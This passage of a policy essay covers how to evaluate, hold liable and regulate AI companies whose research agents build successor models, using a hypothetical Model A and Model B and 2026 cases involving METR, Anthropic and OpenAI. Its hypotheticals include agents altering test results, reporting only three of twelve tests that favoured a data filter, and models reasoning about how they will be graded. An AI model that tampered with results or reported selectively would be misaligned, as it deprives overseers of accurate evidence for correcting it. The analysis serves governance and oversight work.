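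| Before first internal use | 21 | The year's gain, before anyone relied on Model B |
| Before use on research | 0 for Model A, 21 or later for Model B | Weak oversight of the agents, before each search |
| Every six months | Depends on the calendar | Model B during its internal use, with a 38% chance |
| After a set gain in capability | 21, if the company tests at once | The year's gain |
| Before release | 31 | The year's gain, ten weeks late |

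By week 31, the second search could be over and the company could be two weeks into training the next model. A bad result could still stop the sale of Model B, but it would come too late to keep Model B out of the research.

Before the training run, Model B doesn't exist and can't be tested, but the company may have a forecast of how it will perform. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to METR's list of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes. An evaluator could take a copy of the forecast before the run and compare it with the finished model's results. If Model B did far better than expected, the company would know that it didn't understand its agents' methods very well and would have good reason to investigate further before using the model.

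An evaluation before first internal use needs a clear definition of when that use begins, because researchers often try out unfinished versions of a model. Brinsa reports that METR's study of Anthropic used the day a model became available to most employees. That date is easy to record, but a small team's agents could work with the model for weeks before then. The evaluator also needs a secure place to run the model, because several of the year's break-ins happened during tests.

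The start of research use is a better time for the main evaluation, because the evaluator can examine the model together with the permissions, monitors and reviewers that will surround it. The requirement would also apply to Model A, before the first search. A company could claim that research use began later than it did, but its computing logs would show which model the agents were running on. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research would leave time for a short evaluation, but not for one as long as METR's.

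A company could avoid this trigger by improving Model A in many small steps and never declaring a new model. To prevent this, a rule could require a new evaluation whenever the total gain since the last one reaches a set limit. Six months of progress on Anthropic's earlier trend was 6.8 points on its capability index, so the limit might be 6.8 points. Model B would gain twice that in one step. Testing unfinished versions during the training run could give some warning, but much of the gain may arrive only with reinforcement learning near the end.

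### Why six months is no longer six months

Fixed intervals are simple to enforce, but the faster models improve, the more progress they make between assessments. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 came about six months apart, in February and August. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace of progress. At that pace, six months bring as much progress as 11.4 months did before, and the company would need an assessment every 3.2 months to limit the progress between assessments to what six months used to bring.

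| Pace compared with before | Earlier progress covered in six months | Interval needed to keep the old spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.9 times | 11.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 2.8 times | 16.8 months | 2.1 months |

The first and last rows are the ends of METR's 95% interval. A cautious regulator would choose something close to two months, less time than METR needed for its study.

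Outside reviews also take time to appear. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. If reviews kept arriving every 26 weeks with the same delay, the latest one would describe models up to 42 weeks old. At 1.9 times its old pace, the company would make as much progress in those 42 weeks as it used to make in 80.

Getting back to 42 weeks' worth would require that the latest review never describe models more than about 22 weeks old. That would take a new review every six weeks with a sixteen-week delay, but only every eighteen weeks with a four-week delay. Faster publication therefore means far fewer reviews are needed, which is probably the best practical argument for evaluators who stay inside the company and don't have to relearn its systems each time.

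Assessments on fixed dates can still miss an important model. Even with one every 3.2 months, there is a 27% chance that none would start during Model B's ten weeks of internal use. Fixed dates work better as a backstop for cases where a company claims nothing important has changed.

### When AI writes, runs or grades the tests

The same agents that build a model may also help to evaluate it. If agents running on Model A wrote the tests for Model B, they might overlook abilities that Model A lacks. They may also have selected Model B's training data, so test questions could accidentally end up in that data. People should at least choose what to test for, since METR's staff had models design evaluations and found none of them useful.

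Running the tests takes more judgement than it appears to. Somebody has to decide which attempts failed for technical reasons and how long the model may think. Even small corrections can change the results. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an early version of its announcement gave the model a hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) of 4.2%. About three hours later the figure was 2%. The rate given for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users.

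Such corrections may be proper, but a governance trigger set at 3% would have produced opposite results on the same afternoon. An outside evaluator therefore needs the settings and the individual attempts as well as the final score.

Grading is riskiest when the grader resembles the model under test. Suppose two graders each miss a fifth of the flawed answers. Both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they have the same blind spots, in which case the second grader adds nothing. Model A's agents helped make Model B, so the two models probably share many blind spots. A model from another company would be a better grader, though perhaps not a fully independent one, because companies train on similar text.

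The tested model may also work out what its grader will reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded. In an update six days later, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies whenever an AI grader finds no failures, so people should regrade a random sample by hand.

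### Can AI judge research proposals?

An evaluator also has to judge whether a piece of research was worth doing and whether it supports the company's claims. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a small part of this ability. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

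The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals that differed by at least two points and for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their preference. A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

The human figure is an estimate. Often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. For the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%. Even experts agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence.

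In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at most other tasks, so the result suggests that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically improve with general ability.

But 92 pairs are too few to rank the models. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would usually score between 40% and 60%. If twenty people did so, the best would score about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5. The below-chance score may be bad luck too. If a model reliably scored below chance, reversing its answers would give a score above chance.

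Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other eighteen right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Better instructions might correct some of this.

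TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. It also covers only proposals, so it can't show whether a model would notice a mistake in a finished experiment. Models did much better in TasteVal, where they saw a score after each attempt. The two tests suggest that companies can trust AI more with research that has a clear measure of success than with decisions about what is worth studying, including which safety research to pursue.

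Other attempts to test research judgement have had trouble finding a correct answer to compare with. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, asked models which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, but its developers doubt that citations are a good measure of quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reviewers' ratings of whether the methods were sound, for 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A larger set reduces the effect of luck on the results, and soundness is closer to what an evaluator has to judge.

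### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders examine its research. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

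For its study of Anthropic's pace, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. It could also ask researchers to explain the numbers. Brinsa says METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and dropped the planned check of its compute allocation.

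METR could study how fast the company was improving the unreleased models without testing them itself. A similar study could have found Model B's jump while the model was still internal. It would have been less useful for finding out whether Model B would sabotage an experiment, because that takes direct tests.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, as it could in METR's review of the August risk report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether a finding depended on information Anthropic had removed. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

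Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". On 27 November, the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) gave much the same answer for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the information was also commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

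Anthropic has a serious reason for removing this material, since a description of exactly how AI speeds up research would help other companies, including careless ones, to do the same. But removing it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic needed to remove. They also can't settle the dispute over research compute without figures of this kind.

METR's study of AI agents inside four companies, earlier in the year, had few such problems. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That study concerned the risk of agents operating outside their company's control, and evidence about this may be less useful to competitors than evidence about faster research. If so, outside evaluation will be least transparent about how much AI speeds up research, which is what a trigger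 for automated research depends on.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds that publishing the evidence lets others evaluate the evaluators. Readers who see only a verdict can't tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. If some evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator or a government institute could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A law could also require publication after a year, when the methods would be less valuable to competitors. Mowshowitz favours the more forceful step of having Congress subpoena the full report.

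### How independent is an invited evaluator?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they let it use their models for free, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money.

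*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) nevertheless argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

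METR criticised both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. This is good evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the company, but it doesn't address the concern about authority. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, and a public body could choose the evaluator.

More staff would cost fairly little, since repeating METR's eleven-week study every 3.2 months would take about two full-time people per company. Finding people with the right expertise and no ties to the industry is probably harder than paying them.

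Deep access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines and taking only their conclusions with them, though the company could then see what they examined.

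### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on staff to speak openly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.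 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company must be able to punish real leaks. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, an evaluator would get more guarded answers in interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

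California's whistleblower rules may not help in such a case, because SB 53 does not include private evaluators among those who can receive a protected report. A law that required outside evaluation could add them. It could also require a written agreement on what staff may share with evaluators and through which channel, so that employees know the limits before the first conversation.

### Auditors by the end of December

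The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may make outside evaluation more common. According to Anthropic, one of the accord's pledges is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

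The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards. This is manageable, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. The bigger concerns are that companies will hire their own auditors and that the hiring deadline doesn't determine when an auditor gets to examine a new model. If the company in the invented case hired an excellent auditor in December but first showed them Model B at its release, the examination would still start ten weeks late.

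## Who is responsible for what an AI research agent builds

An auditor who finds a serious fault in Model B can tell the company, but someone then has to act on it and perhaps pay. "Responsibility" can mean owing the regulatory duty, compensating the people a model harms, or deserving blame or punishment. A party can have one of these responsibilities without the others. A company may owe no report on a model and still have to pay for the damage it does, and an insurer may pay for damage that was nobody's fault.

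Answering all three questions under current law means identifying a responsible person or company. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains why research agents make this harder. An AI system's independence hides the human choices behind it, but the system can't bear the responsibility instead because it is not a legal person.

### Who counts as the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It doesn't define "person", but the word must include companies, because the same definitions refer to one person controlling another and combine their revenue. New York's definition also begins with a person, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 treats even a serious crime by an unsupervised model as a risk for the developer to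 manage, not as an offence by the model.

Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company or public body is the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies the wording on having a system developed as a boundary that needs careful interpretation. This wording suits research agents well, because a company can't escape the definition by arguing that software developed the model.

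Article 3 also excludes from its definition of "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. The company could therefore argue that during Model B's ten weeks of internal use, there is no general-purpose AI model yet, and therefore no provider.

A legal person also does not need people to run it. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company trained a frontier model, it would have all the duties of a frontier developer but might have no staff to carry them out.

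### When the research agent is rented

Suppose a start-up rents research agents from an AI company and chips from a cloud provider, and the agents train a model as large as Model B. The training takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $83 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The start-up becomes the provider in the EU when it sells the model. In California nobody has any obligations, because the training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

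At slightly over 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million, the start-up would be a frontier developer under California's SB 53. It would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the law's penalty clause mentions only *large* frontier developers, so if the start-up's revenue is too low to count as one, the state could not use that clause to fine it for ignoring these duties.

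The definition is less clear if the start-up asked only for a better product and the agents decided to train a new model. "Initiated" and "intends" describe a person's choices, but "has trained" and "has used" don't, and the start-up's account would show who used the chips. Companies should rarely become frontier developers by accident for now, because a $140 million bill is hard to overlook.

The agents' maker may be a better candidate, since it knows most about how they behave. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into a coordinating program, the language model it calls and outside tools, which may all have different suppliers. It assigns responsibility to the coordinating program, which it treats as representing its author's intentions. That makes sense for an agent that books flights, but in research the language model probably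 contributes most of the judgement.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) offers a more practical test, in which liability depends on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The table applies this test to the three candidates.

| Candidate | What it could prevent | What it could pay | Duty for the new model today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up | It can change the goal, or refuse the run or the release | Perhaps little | EU provider on sale; Californian frontier developer above 10^26 |
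| The agents' maker | It can test, restrict or suspend its agents | A lot | Probably none |
| The cloud provider | It can see the size of the run and cut off the chips | A lot | None |

The answer is not certain, because a court might decide that an agent's maker has itself "trained" the model if the agent runs on the maker's servers, much as a contractor builds a house for someone else.

The start-up should owe the main duty, because only it can decide whether the model gets built and sold. The test also supports smaller duties for the others. The maker could be required to tell customers about known weaknesses and keep the agents' records, and the cloud provider could be required to report very large runs. If the agents only modify an existing model, the EU's one-third rule determines whether the start-up becomes a provider.

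New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act bill on terms that address a related problem. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This is fair to the developer, but someone else then needs to be required to supply the missing information.

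### Paying for harm when no person chose the method

Under California law, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. If Model A's agents find a training method that nobody at the company fully understands, and Model B later injures someone because of it, the company will say that it could not have foreseen the harm.

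Kolt notes that the law of agency also limits liability for poor supervision to foreseeable harm, and doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. However, a court could require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A company that lets agents rewrite a model's training can foresee that some changes will make the model less safe. Even if no person chose the method, somebody usually chose how to score it, and doing that carelessly is an ordinary kind of negligence.

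The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is narrow because it leaves defendants their other defences. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agents chose the method by themselves, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to choose it. In the rental example, the start-up and the agents' maker can also blame each other. The law may not cover the cloud provider at all, since renting out chips is not obviously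 developing, modifying or using AI.

Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that a $2 million check would halve this chance. The check prevents $5 million in damage on average, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. If the company does the check and the damage happens anyway, it pays nothing under negligence and $1 billion under strict liability. The remaining risk costs the public $5 million on average, and only strict liability gives the company a financial reason to count that cost when it decides whether to use the model.

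Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide which checks a reasonable company would have made. This is an advantage because hardly anyone has experience supervising research agents.

American product liability is less strict than this. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare a badly designed AI program to a product with a defective design. Courts judge such products by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Gervais and Nay explain that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, not a product, although this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, the court let the claims proceed and focused on the chatbot's design and foreseeable reliance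 on it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds another basis for liability that legal scholars have suggested. Under unjust enrichment, a court could take away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. The paper also notes that no established doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents. Product liability law doesn't fit an agent that a company never sells. If an internal research agent broke into somebody's computers, the computers' owner would probably have to prove that the company was negligent.

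The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product. Claimants have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury and damage to property, so a business that lost money because of Model B would need another legal basis.

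Under either kind of liability, causation may be the hardest thing to prove. The clearest way to show that one of the agents' changes made Model B dangerous would be to retrain the model without it, but that would cost another $83 million, which no injured customer could afford. The directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Gervais and Nay recount that the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with a presumption of causality, but withdrew it. In a negligence case, the injured person may still depend on the company's records of small test runs.

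### What a company "knew" when only its agents had the evidence

Suppose that in week three of the search, one agent writes in its reasoning that another agent has altered test results, but no person reads it. In week nine, the company tells California's Office of Emergency Services that it has found no sign of its agents interfering with research.

SB 53 bans materially false statements whether or not the company knew they were false. It exempts a statement made in good faith only if the statement was also reasonable. If the false assurance was material, the company's ignorance might show that it acted in good faith, but not that the assurance was reasonable. That would depend on whether a sensible company would have searched the agents' records before giving it. A company that searched and missed the note would have a much better defence than one that never looked.

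New York's original RAISE Act prohibited "knowingly" making false statements, according to the National Law Review. Under such wording, the company could argue that nobody there knew the statement was false. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the prohibition in the amended act applies to all frontier developers, large or small.

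Knowledge matters in California too, because developers have 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. An automated monitor might raise an alert that no one opens for a month. If the alert itself counts as discovery, the deadline has passed by then, but if discovery requires a person to know of the incident, the 15 days have not started.

Courts have ways of deciding what a company with human staff knew. Gervais and Nay point out that although corporations have no minds, courts convict them of crimes by aggregating their employees' knowledge. AI agents don't fit neatly into those rules. Under the leading American summary of agency law, which Kolt quotes, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, not agents. Ayres and Balkin would still not let a company plead ignorance of a contract its AI agent made, and the same reasoning could extend to warnings.

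O'Keefe and co-authors' *Law-Following AI* (2025) considers several ways to attribute knowledge to an AI system. A simple rule would treat a system as knowing whatever someone puts into it while it is running. Its written reasoning could also serve as evidence of what it knows, or a court could weigh all the circumstances, as one scholar proposes for companies. The simple rule goes too far if the agent's knowledge also counts as the company's, because agents process so much text that the company would be treated as knowing every line of every log, including thousands of false alarms.

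A workable rule could base what a company is taken to know on the kind of record it holds. An alert from a monitor would count as the company's knowledge as soon as the monitor sent it. If an agent's reasoning contained a plain warning, the company would be presumed to know of it, but could rebut this by showing that it had searched properly. Raw data that no person or program had interpreted would not count. This rule would reward companies for keeping fewer records, so it would work only alongside a duty to keep them.

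The size of a penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might treat an ignored alert as more serious than a missed note. The company pays the penalty. For individuals, Gervais and Nay favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. A manager who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline might deserve punishment under such an offence. Sometimes no individual will deserve punishment, but the company can still compensate the victims.

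### Competing theories of AI agency

Legal scholars disagree about how to describe an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin note that much of the law depends on intentions, which AI programs lack, so companies might escape liability by using such programs. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. Courts should therefore presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, they write, and hold the people behind it to an objective standard such as reasonable care.

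Reasonable care is hard to define for a task that no human team has done, and if every frontier company gave its agents the same excessive freedom, that freedom might start to look normal. Ayres and Balkin address this with a standard that also covers the decision to use AI at all and allows strict liability as an alternative. Gervais and Nay object that anyone who denies that AI has intentions underestimates how readily courts already construct intent from outward conduct. The two pairs seem to disagree less than this suggests, since both want courts to do more of what they already do.

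Kolt uses the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to identify problems rather than as a set of rules to apply directly. Under that law, human agents must stay within their authority, tell their principal what matters, and appoint subagents only with consent or in an emergency. The rule on subagents is useful for research agents because they can launch copies of themselves or train other agents. A company that has never decided whether its agents may do this has not fully defined their authority.

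But agency law makes a principal's liability depend on control, so a company might reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt recognises this danger, and the test applied to the start-up above addresses it. Under that test, a company that could have controlled its agents should be liable even if it chose not to. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also objects that agency-based approaches rely on the common law and leave out other legal systems. This matters for any rule meant to work in most of Europe, although Kolt's test itself doesn't depend on the common law.

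O'Keefe and co-authors want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and to require companies in high-stakes settings to design agents that refuse to break the law. Critics call this anthropomorphic, since many offences require a state of mind. O'Keefe and co-authors reply that an intention can be understood as a plan or disposition that shapes behaviour, and that courts already infer human intentions from outward signs. Critics also argue that duties for agents would let developers escape responsibility, but the proposal would also require developers to make sure their agents follow the law.

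The proposal would help if an agent were told to hide an incident from a regulator. It would help less with a capability jump, because finding a better training method is legal, and Model A's agents could have produced Model B without breaking any law.

The boldest option is to make the agent a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable: tying each agent to a legally responsible human, or giving it personhood along with assets that could pay a court judgment. Personhood has some appeal when nobody can find the responsible human. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder whose agents do the market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch, and notes that it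 could be hard to hold the founder liable for everything the agents do.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for an AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding someone responsible for what it does, in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. An AI given only personhood would have no representative, no assets and no mechanism for stopping it. If the law also required it to hold assets, the assets, rather than the personhood, would protect victims, and an insurance policy could provide that protection without personhood.

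Gervais and Nay also reject personhood and prefer to attribute an AI system's conduct to the company behind it. They argue that attribution is not personhood under another name, because it applies to one legal question at a time, gives the AI no rights and always leaves a human or company responsible. This argument is convincing as long as a company exists to take responsibility.

Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines and finds that each fails when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer. Failing to identify either is unlikely at today's frontier, where somebody has to pay the $83 million training cost. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, training a model like Model B would cost about $2.3 million in two years, and whoever paid for it would be much harder to identify.

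### Officers, signatures, records and insurance

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. Inside a frontier company, four mechanisms could serve many of the same purposes.

| Device | Main use | How it can fail |
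|---|---|---|
| Named accountable officer | Duty and blame | The officer can't stop a run, or hears about it too late |
| Signed approval of consequential steps | Blame | The signer relies on the agents' own summary |
| Provenance record for training changes | Compensation, and proof of what the company knew | The company leaves changes out |
| Insurance | Compensation | Insurers can't estimate the risk, or the loss exceeds the policy |

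SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices, but not to name a responsible officer. Anthropic already has a responsible scaling officer, and a law could require every large developer to appoint a similar officer with the power to stop a run. The officer should answer for personal failures, such as ignoring an alert, but not for every bad result, or sensible people would refuse the job. SB 53 already requires developers to send staff warnings to officers and directors every quarter, and it could require them to include the most serious warnings from agents' records.

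Unlike an action log, a provenance record traces the finished model back to the changes that produced it. For each change to the training data, code or reward signal, it shows which agent and model version proposed it, which runs tested it and who approved it. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions, and five years would be a reasonable minimum for provenance records too. The provenance record is probably the most valuable of the four devices, because an officer, a court and an insurer would all rely on it.

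Insurance ensures that money is available, which matters most for the start-up. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, the insurer would need $1 million a year just to cover the expected loss. At one in a hundred, it would need $10 million. Nobody can reliably tell these risks apart yet, but a large developer could afford even the higher figure, which is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed any ordinary policy, so governments would have to decide in advance who pays the rest.

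### When a signature becomes a formality

In the monitoring example, agents submitted 600 changes a week, or 4,800 over an eight-week search. An officer who spent five minutes on each change before approving the large training run would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, which is longer than the search. The officer will therefore approve the run based on a summary that the agents probably wrote.

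A signature on a summary can still be meaningful, but only if the signer could realistically have refused. The signer needs evidence that the agents did not select, enough time to examine the most important changes, and the authority to delay an expensive run. Twenty minutes, for example, would not be enough time if there were 4,800 changes. A company could check whether signers can realistically refuse by recording how long they had the file, what they opened, and how often they sent something back.

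A signature given without meaningful review can be worse than none, because it makes an employee look responsible for a decision they had no real chance to affect. It would be better to require fewer signatures and give the signer more time for each. The signer might examine the twenty changes with the largest measured effects and a random sample of the others, and state in writing which evidence came from outside the agents' own report.

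### Who would answer for Model B

Suppose the filter from the monitoring example, which removed a tenth of Model B's training text, also removed most of the medical warnings. A customer follows Model B's advice and is badly hurt.

The company that trained and sold Model B owes whatever regulatory duties apply to a company of its size and location, and it can't transfer them to Model A. It would probably also have to pay damages. AB 316 prevents it from arguing that the agents acted alone, and it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because anyone who deletes a tenth of a model's training text should expect to lose something useful. The customer would still have to show that the filter or some other fault caused the injury, and a good provenance record would make that much easier.

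It is less clear who is to blame. The agents ran twelve tests of the filter and reported the three that favoured it. The employee who approved the change saw only those three and had a few minutes to decide. Punishing that employee would be unfair and would do little to prevent the same problem in the next model. The manager who designed the approval process is a better candidate for blame if they knew that approvers saw only what the agents chose to report. If an earlier audit had identified this flaw and the manager had left the process unchanged to save time, a charge of recklessness might seem reasonable.

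## Licences, pauses and bans aimed at automated AI research

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts act only after somebody has been hurt. A licence, pause or ban would let an authority stop the work before that happens. The proposals published in 2026 range from a government test whose result a company may ignore to a ban backed by prison sentences.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

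OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviews each provision. Under the blueprint, a developer would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate a frontier model for severe risks before releasing it. CAISI would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation result.

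Khan concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five companies each release one model a quarter and CAISI has one team, which needs six weeks per model. The team would finish two evaluations each quarter, and the other three models would go on sale unexamined.

An evaluation could matter even if CAISI can't veto a release, because a company that released a model against CAISI's written advice would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Khan thinks liability would give the other obligations consequences, but the blueprint covers it in a single principle.

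The blueprint also relies on measuring recursive self-improvement, for which there is no agreed method yet. OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the companies it measures. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did that before CAISI was ready, California's working law would disappear with nothing functional in its place.

For Model B, the evaluation would come before release, so it wouldn't interrupt the ten weeks of internal use.

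### Anthropic's power to block, and a speed limit

Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the accompanying essay by its chief executive, Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. The framework takes the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. The government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that outsiders have downloaded.

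In his November essay, Amodei extended this to work inside the company. He argued that the government should be able to block internal training and internal deployment, as well as releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public and a defined administrative process has been followed. The government could use this power to stop Model B's training run or to keep the finished model out of the agents' next search. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the power but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

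Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei proposes this because recursive self-improvement is a spectrum, from models that write code to filter data to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. With a waiting period, nobody has to determine where on that spectrum a company stands. The agency would need to know when the company finished the model and when it began using it for research, and somebody would still have to decide what "significantly greater" means.

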